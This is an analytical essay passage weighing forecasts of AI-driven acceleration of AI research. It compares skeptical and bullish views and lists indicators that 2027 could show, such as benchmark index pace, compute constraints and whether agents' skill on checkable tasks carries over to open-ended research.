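Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI may automate AI research and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They also expect people and organisations to limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities do.

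If they are right about open-ended tasks, benchmark trends exaggerate how soon agents can run a research programme, and so how soon a twentyfold speedup could come. Their point about organisations is weaker for AI companies than for others. A hospital may take years to change how it works, whereas the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose about fourfold within months. But human approval and review still take time in AI companies.

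In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that the feedback from AI to its own improvement is too weak to sustain itself. He calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If his measure is comparable to the product of elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues use, his estimate implies a value of 0.1 to 0.2 today, compared with 0.56 in their rough calibration. Naam published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and he acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI. His later comparison of benchmarks with real work supports the same conclusion.

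Another reason for doubt is that recent gains came with enormous growth in spending on compute, which may not continue. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* mentions a possible worldwide shortage of compute around 2028. Its author gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks nobody knows whether progress would fizzle out or "go vertical" if research labour far outgrew compute.

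Panels of experts have not narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030. Participants in the July 2025 workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how far automation would go. Toner and colleagues warned that new evidence might not settle the matter, because the same result can fit several views. Stating in advance what each view predicts therefore helps.

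### What could 2027 settle?

For the speedup to grow from 2.4 times in November 2026 to 20 times by the end of 2027, it would have to double about every four and a half months, reaching nearly 5 in the spring and nearly 10 in August. Assuming progress is split evenly between algorithms and compute, Anthropic's index would be rising by about 45 points a year in spring and over 80 in August, compared with 29 recently. If it is still rising by about 30 points a year in late summer, a twentyfold speedup in 2027 is very unlikely, because even a few months of noisy scores would show a near-tripling of the index's pace.

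**Did AI cause the speedup?** If Anthropic was mostly catching up, it should slow towards its competitors' pace once it has caught up. If agents are responsible, other companies that use them heavily should speed up too, even if their compute and staff grow no faster than before. OpenAI is the obvious company to watch, because its benchmark scores have barely accelerated so far.

**Can labour make up for scarce compute?** If the reported uplift rises from 12 to 50 during 2027, the multiplier should more than double under Redwood Research's formula. It would rise by about 60% with an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights, and by less than a tenth with an elasticity of 0.5. The polls are too unreliable to distinguish the first two cases, so the randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would be a better test.

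**Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to open-ended research?** Repeating the Princeton case studies with 2027 models would show whether agents still settle for weak results when nobody gives them a score. If the agents produced papers that the original researchers would accept, that would support the AI Futures Project's view, and would be close to the evidence that METR's superforecasters said would change their forecasts. If TasteVal's multiplier rose above 10 while experts still rejected the agents' papers, that would support the view of Kapoor and colleagues. OpenAI's record of real research tasks is another check, particularly if agents begin to complete, without human help, work that takes people several days.

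If 2027 passes without a twentyfold speedup, forecasters who thought it likely should lose some credibility, though *AI #194* points out that a well-calibrated forecaster's median date should be too early half the time. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. If companies agree to limits like those Pachocki proposes, the lack of a speedup would be weak evidence of how fast research could have gone.
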